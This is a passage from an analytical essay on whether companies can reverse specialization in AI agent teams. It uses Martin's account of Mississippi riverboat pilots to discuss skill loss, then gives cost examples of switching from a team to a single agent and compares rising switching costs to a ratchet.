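Martin's example closest to a team is the Mississippi riverboat pilots whom Mark Twain described. They memorized the river during a demanding apprenticeship. A pilots' association then set up locked boxes at wharves, where members shared reports on river conditions. Association pilots grounded fewer boats and traveled faster, although they were less skilled on average. Martin argues that pilots trained under this system could not manage without the reports. Most of the evidence comes from Twain's memoir, which Martin describes as anecdotal, and Twain disliked the association.

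In *Cultural Scaffolding and Technological Change*, Martin (2019) adds that the loss appears mainly in the generation that grows up with the technology, because the first users learned the old way. Technology can also improve existing ways of learning or lead to new ones, as cars led to driver's education.

This argument, too, applies to AI teams only by analogy. Programmers who learned their trade before an AI team arrived could take over if it failed, while those hired later might not be able to. But a single AI agent doing the same work would have the same effect. Martin's argument is therefore more relevant to removing AI from a job than to replacing a team with one agent.

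A narrower version does apply to teams. Employees who have only supervised separate roles may not know how to specify or judge the complete job. The same employees would have to prepare complete tasks for retraining, so the loss of their skills could prevent retraining even while it remains technically possible.

### Possible but not worth paying for

A company may be able to undo its AI team's specialization and still decide not to. Suppose one agent could do the team's job equally well and save $12,000 a month, but switching would cost $200,000 in new software, tests and staff training. The switch would pay for itself in about 17 months. If the company expects to replace the whole system within a year, it has no financial reason to switch.

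Waiting can make the switch less attractive, even if the agents don't change. If the company adds two programs a year that rely on the team's messages, and each would cost $25,000 to convert, then after two years the switch costs $300,000 and takes 25 months to pay off. This resembles a type 1 ratchet, because each added program makes switching more expensive.

The resemblance is limited because a company can plan ahead, whereas natural selection works only on present advantage. A company can accept 17 months of losses for later savings, or store the old weights and a set of complete tasks before it needs them.
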